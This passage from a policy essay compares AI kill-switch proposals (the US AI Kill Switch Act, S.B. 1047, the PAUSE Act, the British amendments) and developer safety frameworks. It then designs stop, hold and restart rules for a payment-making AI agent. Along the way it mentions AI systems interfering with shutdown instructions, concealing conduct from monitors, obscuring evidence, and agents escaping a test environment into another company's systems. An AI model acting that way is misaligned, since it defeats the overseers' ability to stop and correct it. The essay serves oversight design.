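The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, is the most detailed current proposal. It would cover companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. The table compares it with two earlier California proposals, neither of which became law.

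| Proposal | Who could stop what | Trigger | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to cut off users, stop a model's output or shut the system down | A defined incident has occurred | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, and to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024 | A developer would have had to be able to shut down a model and the versions derived from it that it controlled | Conditions that the developer set in advance | The developer would have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure |
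| PAUSE Act, not enacted | A companion chatbot's operator would have had to stop its replies to a user | A second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours | A human moderator would have decided what happened next |

Under the House bill, an incident would include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A "loss-of-control scenario" would also count, with no minimum amount of harm, so an agent that pursues an unintended goal might qualify even if it does little damage.

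The definition excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could cause disputes over cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test but spread to another company's systems. The bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left, but it does not define "other structured testing". The exclusion would be better if it covered only events that stay inside the test environment.

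The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the government would then verify. A petition would not suspend the order, and it would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. Fines for disobeying could reach $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting.

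Rep. Lieu's office says the bill would establish a graduated response, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. The draft text requires the Secretary only to consider such a framework when writing the rules, although any emergency order would have to be proportionate. Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that the bill was still in committee on September 15.

Feldgoise and colleagues also list a Senate bill, S. 5417, and an executive order by California Governor Gavin Newsom among recent kill-switch proposals. Newsom issued the order on September 18, 2026, to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of a kill switch. An executive order directs state agencies, so the power to make private companies stop their systems would probably require legislation.

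The PAUSE Act is the proposal most like a hold on a single action, although it concerned chatbots. It named a trigger and would have stopped one conversation while leaving the service running for everyone else. But the moderator would have worked for the operator, so the decision would have stayed inside the company.

### The British amendments

British lawmakers tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let the government close data centres if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Lord Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

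Hale (2026) reported on September 14, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the UK government had rejected calls for a kill switch. Six days earlier, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support a separate bill to ban superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower measures against national-security risks.

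A British kill switch could not shut down a data centre in another country, and shutting one down in Britain could interrupt hospitals and banks that share it. The lack of reach abroad is less serious when stopping a single payment, because a British company's own program can block the payment wherever the model runs.

### What company frameworks commit to

The leading developers' safety frameworks mainly cover decisions to develop or release a model. The versions that Perez examined in October 2026 include little about stopping one that is already running.

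| Framework | Commitment to stop or delay | Provision for a running system |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Delay development and deployment as needed in some competitive situations | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Withhold deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Halt further development at a "Critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards | Containment and restricted permissions, but no halt |
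| Microsoft, version 2 (2022) | Discontinue a system, as one option, if it proves unfit for its purpose | Overseers must be able to understand how to interrupt it, and developers must describe how to turn features off |

Microsoft's standard also requires developers to state how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint. This helps anyone planning a stop, but the standard does not require that the system be stoppable.

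A halt can cover only part of the work on a model. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued development in isolated environments.

Companies can stop a running system without a written commitment to do so, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did after the incidents at Hugging Face and on government websites. A written rule still helps because it can settle beforehand who decides and on what evidence. A rule requiring a pause until someone had explained the agents' communication might have led OpenAI's on-call staff to stop the test run on June 27.

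The developer also judges most of the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments and may be able to obscure evidence. It recommends a very high standard of evidence as the remedy, but Perez considers this a poor response to systems that can obscure evidence.

### Working rules from trading and oil refining

Article 12 of RTS 6, the EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, already requires an investment firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue to which it is connected. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Under Article 2, its compliance staff must have access to the switch or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

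An invoice company could copy all of this by keeping one list of unsent and unaccepted payments, recording which agent requested each one, and making sure that someone who can cancel them is always reachable. Like a payment stop, the rule does not reverse transactions that have already been completed. Cancelling every open order can also be costly, for example if a firm has bought one security and is waiting to sell another to offset the risk.

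California's refinery rule covers cases where the person who notices a hazard is not the person in charge. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", and other workers only have the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one.

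Holding a payment is much safer than shutting down a refinery, so the invoice company can let any employee order a short hold instead of only recommending one.

### An escalation path for the invoice agent

Suppose the agent requests the $40,000 payment to the new account at 2:00 p.m., while the monitor is offline. The payment stays on hold throughout this example, and the roles and times below are illustrative.

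| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | On-call technician | Tries to restore the monitor |
| 2:00 p.m. | Payments approver | Phones the supplier on the number already on file, then approves or refuses |
| 2:10 p.m. | Deputy approver, if the approver is silent | Makes the same call and decision |
| 2:20 p.m. | Duty finance manager, if both are silent | Makes the same call and decision |
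| 3:20 p.m. | Agent program, if nobody has answered | Holds the payment until the next working day and puts it first in the approver's queue |

If the monitor is still offline at 3:20 but someone has approved the payment, a second person can independently check the account instead. Without that check, the payment waits. If the monitor comes back online and flags probable fraud after an approval, the duty finance manager investigates before anyone releases the money.

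Only an unanswered request moves to the next person. A refusal ends the process unless somebody produces new evidence.

If, as assumed earlier, each person is unavailable 20% of the time and otherwise answers 95% of requests within an hour, each has a 76% chance of answering within an hour. By 3:20, all three have had at least an hour, so if their absences are independent, the chance that nobody has answered is at most about 1.4% (0.24³). With a late fee of $200, the default costs less than $3 per request on average. If a shared cause such as a company holiday makes all three unavailable 2% of the time, the chance that nobody has answered rises to about 3%, and the average cost is still low.

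The path covers a payment the gate has already held, but the company also needs rules for stopping an agent when somebody notices a problem the gate missed.

| Role | What they may order | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A hold on all the agent's payments | 15 minutes, with an immediate alert to the duty finance manager |
| Duty finance manager | A longer hold, or a request that the bank cancel an order | Until the next working day, unless the finance director extends it |
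| On-call technician | Revocation of the agent's bank key, or a shutdown | Must first check whether an order needs cancelling, unless a criminal is using the key |
| Finance director and head of security, together | A restart after a revocation or shutdown | Only after the checks described below |

A warning from the bank or the supplier should be enough for any employee to impose the 15-minute hold. When the 15 minutes are up, the suspicious payment must stay on hold until someone decides on it, and the other payments must go through the gate again.

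The company also needs agreements with other firms. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance, but Perez points out that it does not define what they must do for each other during a stop. A contract can name an emergency contact at the bank, list the employees who may request a cancellation and specify how the bank will verify them.

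### Protecting people who stop in good faith

People who have the authority to order a stop may not use it. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study of unstable landing approaches. Company rules require pilots to abandon these landings and go around, but they do so only about 3% of the time. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that incentives discourage using an AI kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts operations and helps competitors.

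The invoice company can reduce those consequences for the individual. It could adopt a policy of not disciplining anyone who had a reason at the time for holding a payment, even if the payment turns out to be genuine. It should charge late fees to a central budget instead of that person's department. Managers should also review frauds that nobody stopped, or employees will learn that only a needless stop attracts attention.

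Existing legal protection is narrower. California and Connecticut bar developers of the most capable models from retaliating against safety employees who report certain catastrophic risks. These laws protect employees who report risks, so they would not help an accounts clerk who pauses an invoice agent.

The protection should not cover deliberate misuse. London's railway byelaws make it an offence to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", which is a sensible test because it depends on what the person had reason to believe. The program should therefore record who imposed each hold and ask for a short reason, but it should apply the hold without waiting for the answer.

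### Keeping a stop in place and ending it

A stopped system can become dangerous again when someone changes what was holding it. Perez describes the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where an engineer parked an oil train on a slope using air brakes and too few hand brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut the engine down, which left nothing to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

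Restarting a gate's server could release held payments in a similar way. The program should store each hold outside the server's temporary memory, and after any maintenance a technician should confirm that the holds are still there.

Aviation offers a good model for ending a stop. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, without setting a date for its return. They lifted the order in November 2020 and required specified repairs on each aircraft before it flew again. The company's two restart officers could likewise require evidence that:

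- staff have found and fixed the cause, and tested the repair with fake payments;
- the bank has confirmed the status of every unfinished order;
- the gate, the monitor and the stop controls all work;
- someone who did not make the repair has checked it.

Payments to new accounts should resume last, after a few days of routine payments without problems. If the two officers disagree or do not answer, the agent stays off and staff pay urgent invoices by hand.

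### Central or distributed authority

A single public authority could in principle coordinate a stop across a model provider, a cloud company and a bank. Perez notes that it would need a working channel to each of them and would have to put their actions in the right order and verify every result. The weakness of voluntary cooperation is that nobody can compel the participants. Security companies, domain registries and internet providers worked together against the Conficker worm from 2008, but any of them could leave.

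A central authority can also order too broad a stop. After the Deepwater Horizon accident, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government then issued a second order with the same effect. Deepwater permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A government that could shut down AI services might also use that power against a company or critic it disliked.

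Perez proposes an emergency power over the infrastructure, with safeguards against such misuse. Each order would identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, limit disruption to others and expire soon unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. It would also state the conditions for resuming and who could certify that they were met, and affected companies could seek prompt review. The US Clean Air Act similarly limits the environmental regulator's own emergency orders to 60 days. After an order expired, a company could restart its agent, or keep it off if it was still unsafe.

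The right intervention also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an internet address or an account may be enough against a criminal who uses a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broader stops at once. Only the escaped agent gives a strong reason for central coordination. A central authority would respond too slowly to a suspicious payment and would know less about it than the supplier.

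Letting more people order a stop creates more opportunities for mistakes and impersonation, but a short hold limits the damage. Suppose the company has 200 employees and each imposes one needless 15-minute hold a year. If the company makes 1,000 payments a month, spread over working hours, these holds would delay about 300 payments a year. At $5 per delay, they would cost $1,500 a year, so letting every employee impose holds would pay for itself if it stopped one $40,000 fraud every 26 years. The same calculation would not justify letting all 200 employees revoke the bank key, because restoring the key takes longer and an impostor could revoke it to stop the company from cancelling a fraudulent order.
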